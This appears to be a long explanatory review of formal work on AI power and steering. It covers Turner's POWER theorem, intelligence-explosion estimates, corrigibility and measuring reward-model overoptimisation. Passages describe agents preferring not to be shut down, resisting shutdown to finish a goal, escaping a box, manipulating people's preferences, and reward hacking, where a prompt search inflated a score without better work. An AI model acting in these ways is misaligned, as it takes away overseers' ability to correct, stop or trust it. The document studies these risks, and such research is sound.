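Empowerment gives equal weight to every situation an agent can tell apart, even useless ones. Turner and colleagues' POWER is closer to Arrow's measure. It is the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from a given state.

A reward function $R$ represents each goal by assigning a number to every state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward that an agent starting in state $s$ could expect to collect in total. The discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, since each further step multiplies them by $\gamma$. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

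$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in state $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step, which keeps the result finite when $\gamma$ is close to 1.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, which the agent can never leave. The right path leads to a junction where it can choose among three end states. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the agent in the left end state gets 1/2 per step on average, so its POWER there is 1/2. At the junction it can pick the best of three, so its POWER there is 3/4.

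A patient agent hardly cares about rewards along the way, so it heads for the end state with the highest reward. Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so the path with more options is best for three goals in four.

This calculation assumed independent random rewards. Turner and colleagues get a similar result without that assumption by starting with any reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states. Suppose the four end states are worth 10, 7, 3 and 1. Of the 24 ways to assign these numbers, 6 put the 10 on the left and 18 put it on the right. As with Pac-Man, swapping two rewards turns each assignment that favours the smaller side into one that favours the larger.

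Their main theorem applies this argument to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run patterns that the agent could settle into, where each pattern gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns $D'$ into part of $D$, and that the agent's other worthwhile patterns share no states with these two sets. Then, for any reward function, at least as many shufflings make only $D$ contain a best pattern as make only $D'$ contain one. Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem also gives a ratio, which is three to one in the fork example.

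Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown. Being switched off is usually a single end state, while an agent that stays on can settle into many others. Staying on is therefore the better choice under most ways of shuffling a reward function's values among states.

The action that leads to more POWER isn't always the best one. In an invented example with the same numbers as theirs, a traveller can take one road to village A or another straight to village B. A third road runs from A to B and on to C, and nobody can turn back. A patient traveller has POWER of 3/4 in A, where all three villages are still available, and 2/3 in B, where only two are. But going to A is worthwhile only for someone who likes A best. Anyone who prefers B or C gets there sooner by going straight to B, so the road with less POWER is better for two of the three goals.

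### Which goals, and which agents

When Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) gave a talk on power in 2020, an audience member objected that the results depend on which goals go into the average. If most of the possible goals favoured being switched off, the switched-off state would have the most POWER. Turner replied that with finitely many states, one can spread the probability evenly over reward functions, but admitted that it is less clear what this means with infinitely many.

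Shuffling is a better answer because it works for any starting goal, including the goal of being switched off. But it counts every shuffled version equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions may be much more likely in practice, since AI designers try to choose good reward functions rather than assign rewards at random.

POWER has the same difficulty as counting options, because we have to decide what counts as a single state. Suppose a lamp stands at the left end of the fork, and the agent can permanently set it to red, green or blue when it arrives. If we treat the three colours as different states with independent rewards, then left and right both have POWER of 3/4, and half of all goals favour each. Few people would say that the lamp gives the agent as much power as two more destinations would.

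Another objection is that the theorem concerns optimal agents, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues accept this and state that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends some of the results to agents that always come close to the best possible value. In the fork example, an agent that falls short by at most 0.1 still has POWER of at least 0.65 at the junction and at most 0.5 in the left end state. The extension applies to agents that are nearly optimal for some known goal, but not to a trained system that often makes large mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability condition covers more cases because it doesn't require the agent to perform well.

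In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what to expect of a perfectly rational agent with randomly chosen desires. Gallow finds that such an agent would be slightly biased towards choices that leave it more choices later, which agrees with Turner and colleagues. But Gallow denies that having more options is the same as having power in the ordinary sense. More options take longer to consider, and having more than other people can cause resentment.

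Gallow also distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with most goals, but most people don't try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and invent new technology.

This is a fair objection to inferring that an agent will try to reach a state because it has high POWER, and the villages illustrate the same gap. It has less force against the theorem, which is about the best thing to do after counting all the penalties in the reward function. The effort of reading a long menu is more of a problem, because POWER assumes an agent that compares all its options instantly and without effort.

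### The chess novice and the master

Suppose a chess master and a novice who learned the rules this morning each start a game as White. Both have 20 legal first moves, and each move leads to a different position, so both have log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, of empowerment over the position after the first move. Their empowerment is also equal further ahead if their opponents are the same, because it is calculated using the best possible way of choosing moves, which is then the same for both players.

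POWER doesn't separate them either, because both measures are of opportunity, not skill. For each goal, such as winning, forcing a draw or capturing the queen, POWER uses the results of perfect play from the current position, so it doesn't depend on who is playing. For the same reason, Maisy, who doesn't know the combination to her safe, has as much POWER in front of it as somebody who does.

Effective empowerment does depend on the player, but it is a poor measure of skill because it can rank a novice above a master. A master who always plays the same move in a given position scores zero there, since the position already determines the move, while a novice who picks moves at random scores more than zero.

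Everyday definitions of intelligence have the problem that Hanson raised about wealth and power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of domains, then realising that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks powerful people owe their power mostly to the authority that others give them. One reader replied that a politician with great authority may have little idea what physics and technology would allow them to do with it. Such a politician has opportunities but lacks the skill to use them.

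### Limiting the agent to plans it can find

Turner's talk, *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, addresses this problem with the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Human brains aren't secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate anyone who saw it. An optimal agent would twitch in exactly that way and then pursue its goals, so the person has a great deal of POWER. One reader of the transcript pointed out that flashing lights can already cause epileptic seizures. Turner and colleagues make the same argument without the twitches, observing that there is also a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery.

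TurnTrout proposes replacing the optimal agent with the agent's own way of making plans. We give it a goal, see what plan it comes up with, work out how well that plan would do, and average the results over many goals. In the formal version, a function $\text{pol}$ takes a reward function $R$ and returns the best policy the agent knows for it. When $\gamma$ is below 1,

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=(1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\big],$$

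where $s'$ is the state the agent reaches after its first action. The value on the right is what the agent's own policy would achieve, not the best that any policy could. If the agent always finds an optimal policy, this is the same as ordinary POWER.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has an astronomically large number of possible actions. Half of them lead from the start to a left junction and half to a right junction. At the left junction, half the actions lead to one end state and half to another. At the right junction, one action leads to a third end state, one leads to a fourth, and all the others lead to a fifth. An agent that learns by trying things out will soon know about the first two and the fifth, but will almost certainly never come across the two rare actions. With independent random rewards between 0 and 1 and a very patient agent, the scores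 are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | At the left junction | At the right junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

The world is the same in every row, so the increase from 1/2 to 5/6 at the start is due entirely to learning. Which junction is better also depends on what the agent knows. Ordinary POWER (the bottom row) is higher at the right junction, but an agent that doesn't know about the rare actions can do more from the left one.

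This measure separates the chess players, because the master would come up with better plans for nearly every goal on the board. It also gives the idle builder credit before any house is built, because we can imagine handing the builder drawings of a cottage, a barn and a prison, and work out how each would turn out. Cote makes a related change to measures of freedom, so that an option counts for more if the person is better able to carry it out.

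To use the measure, we have to be able to give an agent a goal and get a plan back. Daniel Filan asked about this after the talk. A program trained to play one Atari game has no obvious place to insert a different goal, even if some change to its neural network would give it one. Turner answered that dividing people into goals and planning methods is a useful simplification even if it isn't literally true, but agreed that having no clear way to insert a goal would be a serious problem for anyone trying to calculate the measure for a real system.

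Ben Pace, another member of the audience, asked how to tell which plans an agent can find. Turner suggested giving the planning method only limited experience, or stopping its search after a set time, but admitted he had no clean answer. These limits can change the result a great deal, since a novice with ten years to think about each move might play quite well and a master with half a second might not.

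Rob Miles raised a problem about time. If an AI locked in a box has thought of a good way out, it already seems to have the power it would have outside. Turner agreed that this is "the big issue". An agent with consistent beliefs can't expect its power to rise, since it would already have counted any increase it expected. It gains power only when something surprises it, such as somebody letting it out of a box it thought it couldn't escape.

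The same problem affects the house-building learner. If we ask an untrained person for a house within five years, their best plan may be to take lessons for a year and then build, and it may well work. By that standard they could build a house even before the lessons, which did little more than bring the house closer and remove the risk of failing the course. If we ask for a house by the end of next summer, success depends almost entirely on whether they have already had the lessons. So even a measure that credits skill needs a deadline, and how much someone gains by learning a skill depends on how soon we expect them to use it.

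## Whether growing ability leads to more steering

Gaining ability doesn't have to lead to more steering, since a person can learn to build houses and never build one. Several AI safety researchers nevertheless expect it to do so in a mind whose abilities keep growing. They argue that new understanding brings new ways of acting, that ability can be used to gain more ability, and that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to become more able.

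### From understanding to agency

Benson-Tilsen makes the argument from understanding in two essays from 2023. It has four steps:

- A mind that becomes much more capable than everyone around it can't have copied its understanding from them, so it must have created much of it.
- Whatever produces its new ideas is hard to separate from its ordinary thinking, so it keeps having new ideas for as long as it runs.
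- Gaining a great deal of new understanding probably requires agency.
- A mind with agency has large effects on the world.

The last step is true almost by definition, because Benson-Tilsen roughly defines an agent as a mind that pushes the world in some direction and has large effects. The argument therefore depends mainly on the second and third steps.

Benson-Tilsen's *A strong mind continues its trajectory of creativity* (2023) defends the second step with the history of writing. Early scribes who had no symbol for a word could combine two they already had, one for the kind of thing the word meant and one for its first sound. Each scribe was only trying to record some particular speech, but these small solutions added up to new scripts. Benson-Tilsen sees no clear line between using old symbols and inventing new ones. He also argues that stopping the process that built a mind needn't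 stop the mind's creativity. Evolution produced human brains, but scientists would keep making discoveries if evolution stopped.

Benson-Tilsen accepted that the AI systems of early 2023 were different, because nearly all their novelty came from training, and people could stop the training and still run the system. One reader thought this counted against the whole argument. Benson-Tilsen had said that a mind could in principle do creative work without keeping any of it, but this seemed "delicate" and "probably unnatural". The reader replied that neural networks already do a lot of reasoning that they then throw away, so it can't be very delicate. Benson-Tilsen answered that humans do something crucial that language models don't, even on tasks that the models perform well.

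That answer has become harder to defend. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and have found better solutions than experts did to one AI safety research problem. Companies use this work to build the next generation of systems, so they keep what a model worked out even if the model does not retain it. The second step therefore seems doubtful for a single model but more plausible for the company's people, models and training runs taken together.

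For the third step, Benson-Tilsen's *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023) argues that a mind has to investigate unfamiliar subjects by itself to learn much that is new, and that this may be inseparable from agency. It also asks what besides an agent would ever find truth in general worth studying. Benson-Tilsen adds elsewhere that understanding has to belong to something that can use it. A computer simulation of a coffee cup contains knowledge about the cup, but without more work it doesn't help anyone pick the cup up or talk about it. Understanding also tends to be useful beyond its original purpose, as when scientists' curiosity about radioactive materials made nuclear weapons possible.

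Benson-Tilsen hedges most of these claims with "might" or "maybe", and also gives reasons on the other side. A new idea doesn't have to bring a new agent with it, since people usually remain much the same after having a new idea. A mind could also refuse to act on new understanding unless it could describe the consequences clearly in its old terms. And some searches are harmless however much they discover. A perfect chess program examines a vast number of positions, but we can tell without following its search that it will win any winnable game and do nothing else, as long as its opponent isn't trying to make it do something else.

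The argument is weakest where it moves from agency to large effects on the world. A mathematician exercises agency in choosing and solving problems, but can do this for forty years while barely changing anything outside mathematics. A mind that studied biology or AI would be more likely to affect things outside its field, because it would need laboratories, computers and experiments.

### Gains that pay for further gains

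The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in what he called an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats this as a question about returns on investment, that is, how much each improvement contributes to the next. A mind can invest its work in more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the improved mind can then invest more work.

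Suppose the first improvement is worth 1 unit and each improvement leads to another that is $k$ times as large. The total is

$$1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots$$

If $k$ is less than 1, the total approaches $1/(1-k)$. If $k$ is 0.8, for example, all the improvements together are worth five times the first one. If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

| Improvements so far | Total if k = 0.8 | Total if k = 1 | Total if k = 1.2 |
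|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 187 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 45,497 |

The time each round takes matters as much as $k$. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more. The reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that atoms release after a delay, so it doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough for the physicist Enrico Fermi to control. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

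Yudkowsky describes evidence for several values of $k$. Computer chess suggests a low value, because each doubling of computing power adds about the same amount to a program's playing strength. If all thinking works like this, a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than a single copy. The world economy suggests a value just above 1, since people have reinvested their discoveries for decades and growth has stayed roughly exponential. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Robin Hanson but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it.

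Yudkowsky's own case for a much higher value starts with human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans didn't take ten times as long as going from earlier ancestors to *Homo erectus*, so returns don't seem to have fallen off sharply. Humans also could never use what they gained from farming or science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expects its growth to be faster than anything in human history.

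### Hanson and the tool company

Hanson replied to an earlier version of this argument in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools, use them to make better ones, and keep the results private until it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Tools often help to improve each other, but these bursts of improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three in human history that had a large and lasting effect on economic growth.

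The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to help a team build better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a computer mouse to the public for the first time, along with video conferencing and an early form of hypertext. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that the team had just missed a few key ideas, or that seeing modern software would have helped them much. He thought most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

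Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project did not turn each result into an input to the next quickly enough. Hanson saw no reason why AIs would build on their own successes better than human teams do. But Engelbart's tools do seem a poor match for Yudkowsky's case, in which an AI improves the designer itself by designing a better AI. The tools helped the engineers without producing any more engineers.

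Hanson's example is better evidence on the narrower question of whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. A large community can speed up enormously without any one member taking over. AI research still fits his account in one respect, since language models use "residual connections", an idea that drew heavily on work in computer vision.

### Estimates for AI research

Economists and AI researchers have since tried to estimate something like $k$ from data. They usually imagine that AI does all the research on AI software while the number of computers stays fixed. They estimate $r$, the number of times the software's efficiency doubles when the research effort behind it doubles. If $r$ is 1.2, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same computers can then run 2.3 times as many automated researchers, and progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.8,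 they can run only 1.7 times as many, and progress slows down.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) concluded that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimated $r$ for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by trial and error. Chan and colleagues give the central estimates as between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it.

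Ho and Whitfill don't trust these figures very much. They measured research effort partly by counting published papers in each field, which leaves out ideas from other fields. They also tried using OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers, which grew at yearly rates of about 1.3 and 0.85, in the continuously compounded units that economists use. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1. If computing makes up about two thirds of research spending, then

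$$r\approx\frac{1.1}{0.67\times 1.3+0.33\times 0.85}\approx 0.96,$$

which is just below the threshold.

A more serious problem is that researchers also need computers to run experiments, and an AI company could multiply its automated researchers without getting any more computers. Under one standard assumption about how labour and computing combine, Ho and Whitfill find that accounting for this limit cuts every estimate to about a third, so 1.2 becomes 0.4 and 1.9 becomes 0.6. However, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its main analysis that labour can easily replace computing in AI research. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

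*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that splits $r$ into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of computing. Both returns have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans slow down the rest, while improving only capability means the same computers have to cover more work.

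Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion happens in 49% of simulations that draw from the uncertain inputs. Most of the uncertainty that could be reduced is about how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. The model covers only the computers that run automated researchers, so the 49% doesn't account for a shortage of computing for experiments or training.

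Other work questions what these efficiency figures measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and that much of the measured gain may come from a few changes that help more in larger training runs. Correcting some earlier analyses that underestimated software progress makes an explosion look more likely, but improvements that depend on scale also require more computing, which makes it look less likely. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, argues that dividing and recombining the work of millions of automated researchers could delay runaway growth. Ho and Whitfill similarly point out that experiments take time to finish, however many researchers there are.

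It is also hard to judge from progress so far. Anthropic says AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues nevertheless think productivity gains are still below the level needed for an explosion, though probably getting close. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations don't imply lasting acceleration, since larger gains don't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner.

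The available estimates therefore fall on both sides of 1, and a value above 1 would show only that ability can grow quickly. Yudkowsky asks how fast an agent could improve if it were trying to, and sets aside agents that don't want to. A system could improve itself for months and still score zero on any ranking of houses, like the trainee whose steering curve stays flat before it rises sharply. Chan and colleagues expect people to use the new systems to develop technology and act in the world, in which case more ability leads to more steering even if the systems have no goals of their own.

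### Many goals, the same first steps

The remaining argument starts with an agent that does have a goal. Knowledge, skill, energy and money help with most goals, so an agent that plans ahead will often try to get them first. The POWER theorem gives a precise version of this claim for having more options. Yudkowsky imagines one agent that wants to fill space with happy civilisations and another that wants to fill it with cheesecakes 200 metres across. Both need matter and energy, and both would do better if they were smarter. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes how much the formal theorems add to this argument. Gallow's milk-buyer also has no reason to invent anything before going to the shop. The argument is strongest for ambitious goals that take a long time.

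If many goals lead to the same first steps, those steps reveal little about the goal. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals*, another essay by Benson-Tilsen, gives the example of a farmer who ploughs, sows, weeds and puts up fences. With each action we become surer that the farmer is growing crops, but we still can't tell whether the farmer will eat them or sell them. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* compares an agent that gathers resources to make paperclips with one that simply wants to hoard them. An agent already has to plan through long chains of intermediate aims, so adding one more at the end shouldn't make planning much harder, and the two could be about equally good at gathering resources.

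Suppose a trainee builder is equally likely to want to build a cottage or a prison. Both need roofs, so watching the trainee learn to frame one leaves the odds unchanged. But if 80% of future prison builders take welding lessons and only 10% of future cottage builders do, seeing the trainee weld raises the chance that they want to build a prison from 50% to 89%. The details of how somebody prepares can therefore be evidence of their goal even when the general pattern isn't.

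Benson-Tilsen accepts this, and thinks that how much we can infer about people's goals from their resources depends on how easily one resource can substitute for another. A traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency is probably planning small purchases nearby. We can infer less from gold or computing power, since the owner can use them for nearly anything. Preparation can also rule out goals. If a farmer keeps growing crops that a hated government is certain to seize, starving that government probably isn't one of the farmer's main goals.

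This makes it hard to forecast steering from a record of growing ability. Two agents might learn the same things and gather the same resources for years, then use them for different purposes. An agent might even have no final goal of its own and be gathering resources for somebody else to use.

### Leaving the choice to people

That last possibility suggests that we could build an AI that makes many things possible while people decide which to do. *Possibilizing vs. actualizing* calls one form of this "corrigibility as possibility-maxing", and says somebody had proposed it before. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, for example by letting people change its goals or switch it off.

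Part of the appeal is that nobody would have to write down everything people care about. An AI that designs better hammers needs to know much less about what makes a good life than one that chooses how to use the world's resources. Another attraction is that people could change their minds. If the AI has made a cottage and a barn possible but built neither, its owners can still pick either one.

Paul Christiano's *Corrigibility* uses the word in a broad sense that includes much of this. Christiano wants AI systems to help him correct mistakes in how he built them, stay informed about what they are doing, and gain and keep control of resources. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes making corrigibility an AI's overriding goal. The AI's purpose would be to empower certain people to guide, correct and control it, and it would protect itself only to help them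 do so.

The word "singular" distinguishes this plan from earlier proposals, which usually gave an AI a useful goal, such as curing cancer, and tried to make it corrigible as well. An AI with the goal of curing cancer has a reason to resist being switched off before it succeeds, so that goal conflicts with corrigibility. According to a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Max Harms, Harms still calls his own plan "extremely dangerous" and thinks that slowing down AI development would be much wiser.

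### Serving every goal equally well

An AI can leave every decision to people and still influence the result, by making some choices much easier than others. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, illustrates this in *Operationalizing compatibility with strategy-stealing* (2020) with an AI that obeys Sundar Pichai, the head of Google. Pichai presumably wants Google to make money, but also wants his family to be safe and the world to go well. If the AI is much better at making money than at anything else, Pichai may give it more and more power to do that, perhaps because Google's competitors are doing the same with their AIs. He then gets less of the other things he values, even though the AI always obeyed him.

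Hubinger had proposed a test for this kind of bias in an earlier post, *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. We give the same AI each goal in a set, measure how much better it does than if it had done nothing, and calculate the standard deviation of the results. In simplified notation,

$$\text{bias}=\operatorname{stdev}_{u\in Y}\big[V_u(\text{AI given } u)-V_u(\text{nothing})\big],$$

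where $Y$ is the set of goals and $V_u$ is the expected value according to goal $u$. A score of zero means that the AI helps every goal equally.

Suppose one AI improves profit by 0.6, family safety by 0.2 and the state of the world by 0.1, while another improves all three by 0.3. Both have an average improvement of 0.3, but the first has a bias of about 0.22 and the second has none. An AI that does nothing also has zero bias, so the test can't replace a measure of ability.

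One reader noticed that even a perfectly fair AI would look biased, because some goals are harder than others. An AI can make plenty of paperclips, for example, but no perpetual motion machines. Hubinger's later version therefore measures success in bits. It ranks possible courses of action by how well they serve a goal, and finds the smallest top fraction $q$ from which a random pick would do at least as well as the AI. The AI's score for that goal is $-\log_2 q$. Suppose an AI does as well as a random pick from the best 1 in 1,024 courses of action for profit, and from the best 1 in 8 for safety. It scores 10 bits for profit and 3 bits for safety, and the standard deviation of its scores is 3.5 bits.

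This puts hard and easy goals on the same scale, but it doesn't solve the case of perpetual motion. If nothing anyone does brings such a machine closer, all actions rank equally. A random pick from any fraction of them, however small, then does as well as the AI, so the number of bits has no upper limit. Hubinger recognises that such goals make actions look far more optimised than they are, and adds a condition that excludes them.

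The choice of baseline is also difficult. Hubinger suggests giving simpler courses of action more probability. A reader pointed out that, under this baseline, an AI with a complicated goal written into its code seems to optimise harder just because the goal takes longer to write down. Hubinger agreed that the measure should correct for this. Another reader connected the test to Flint's definition, and suggested looking for systems that keep all their optimisation power when retargeted to many goals. This approach would also account for how large a change each new goal requires.

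The test assumes that we can separate an AI's method from its goal, but one critic didn't expect a clean separation to be possible. The critic also doubted that a method could be neutral independently of the environment where the AI acts. Hubinger conceded that some methods work better for some goals than for others, but didn't think this was a very serious problem. He was mainly worried about methods that work only for goals that are easy to specify. Avoiding such methods seems achievable even if perfect neutrality isn't, but somebody still has to decide which goals to include. Hubinger listed removing that need as future work, along with trying the test in experiments.

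### Whether people would still be choosing

Benson-Tilsen doubts that an AI could be limited to making things possible. An AI has to investigate to open up new possibilities, and he argues that investigation may bring agency with it. He also suggests that a mind that makes some things possible will go on to make many more possible, until this gradually becomes acting. For example, an AI that designs a hammer may need a forge to test it, then a supply of iron for the forge. Each step is preparation for the hammer, but together the steps could change a whole town.

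Another difficulty with leaving choices to people is that what they want depends partly on what an AI tells them, Steven Byrnes argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. We call this influence advice when we approve of it and manipulation when we don't, but Byrnes knows of no precise way to tell the two apart. He thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation relies on picturing a person's free will as having no causes, but an AI that understood people very well would see causes behind all their choices.

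Byrnes goes through several proposed solutions, and finds problems with each:

- An AI could avoid changing people's values from what they would have been if it had done nothing. Harms offered this as a stopgap and admitted that it would discourage the AI from discussing even the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want too, though he later said that this might be an overstatement.
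- An AI could lead people only towards conclusions they would reach by themselves with unlimited time to think. Byrnes considers this worth exploring but doesn't know how to train an AI to want it.
- An AI could provide information without caring what people end up wanting. But explaining something difficult means caring whether the listener understands, and what people believe affects what they want.
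- An AI could learn from human judgement which conversations are good ones. Human judgement can itself shift over time, and the AI might gradually shift it.

He also considers Demski's account of agency, in which an observer can predict an agent's results but not its actions. Somebody brainwashed by an AI into wanting paperclips would still count as an agent under this definition if they made a clever plan to get some, so the definition can't be used to detect that anything has gone wrong.

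The bits from earlier sections roughly measure how much of the choosing people would do. Suppose there are about a trillion possible designs for a house, or $2^{40}$, and an AI architect narrows them down to eight drawings. The client then picks one, which takes 3 bits, while the AI's narrowing accounts for the other 37. If all eight drawings are cottages, the client cannot choose any other kind of house.

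But those 3 bits may be the ones the client cares about, and people who hire human architects accept much the same arrangement. It matters more whether the client can reject all eight drawings, ask what the AI left out and get a truthful answer. A client who can do this still has a real say over the house, even though the AI did most of the searching for a design.

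## How steering and ability are measured in AI systems

Best-of-n sampling is one of the simplest ways to steer a language model. The model writes n answers to the same request, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest rating. Researchers can use it to measure steering that has actually happened, whereas most tests of AI systems measure what a system is able to do or how quickly it learns to do something new.

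### Picking the best of n answers

Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Each was equally likely to turn out best, so by rank the winner scores log₂ 16 = 4 bits. We can also measure how far the selection changes what the user is likely to see. This is the KL divergence between the answers after selection and the answers the model writes by default, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give as

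$$\text{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The natural logarithm gives a result in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits. For 16 answers, the result is 2.773 − 0.938 = 1.835 nats, or 2.65 bits.

The formula can be derived by ranking everything the model might write on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), so that a single answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ answers falls below a point $q$ only if all $n$ do, which has probability $q^n$, so selection multiplies the probability density at $q$ by $nq^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\ln(nq^{n-1})$ over the selected answers. Since $\ln q$ averages $-1/n$ over those answers, the result is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$.

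| Answers | Bits by rank | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 |
| 60,000 | 15.87 | 14.43 |

The two columns differ because the best of 16 answers is among the top sixteenth of what the model could write only about 64% of the time. A method that always picked a random answer from the top sixteenth would have a KL divergence of exactly 4 bits.

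The formula assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound in general. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, always getting the better one takes 1 bit, whether we pick from 16 attempts or 60,000.

Best-of-n sampling avoids the usual difficulty of imagining a world without the optimiser, because we can run the model without the selection. But this baseline already contains everything the model learned in training, so the number of bits measures only the selection and leaves out the writer's ability. A terrible writer and an excellent one both score 2.65 bits when somebody picks the best of 16 attempts. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model gained less from selection than a smaller one, although its answers were better overall.

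### Selecting too hard

The scoring program is usually a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so the answer it rates highest may not be the best one.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect on models from the GPT-3 family. Human judgements are expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for people and used its preferences to train much smaller ones. They then selected answers with a small model and checked them with the large one. As selection got stronger, the large model's score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling it followed

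$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\text{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and beyond that point each extra bit of selection makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using up to 1,000 answers per request and then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still held.

The number of bits therefore measures how hard somebody selected, but not whether people benefited. It is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to earn higher ratings, moves it much further from its starting point than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, and some of that movement may be unrelated to the ratings. For example, if training made a model switch to British spelling, the KL divergence would rise even if spelling didn't affect any reward model's scores.

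More recent work shows that the rise and fall isn't inevitable. If a reward model rates every answer three points too high, it still ranks them correctly, so stronger selection does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that, for best-of-n sampling and a close relative, true quality changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists the possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It also describes a search over prompts that raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt made the model copy the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

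How much selection is safe depends on how much the scorer knows about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the average gain in quality can't exceed roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(pM)\}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers' quality, $K$ is the KL divergence in nats, $M$ is the number of comparisons available to the scorer, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request.

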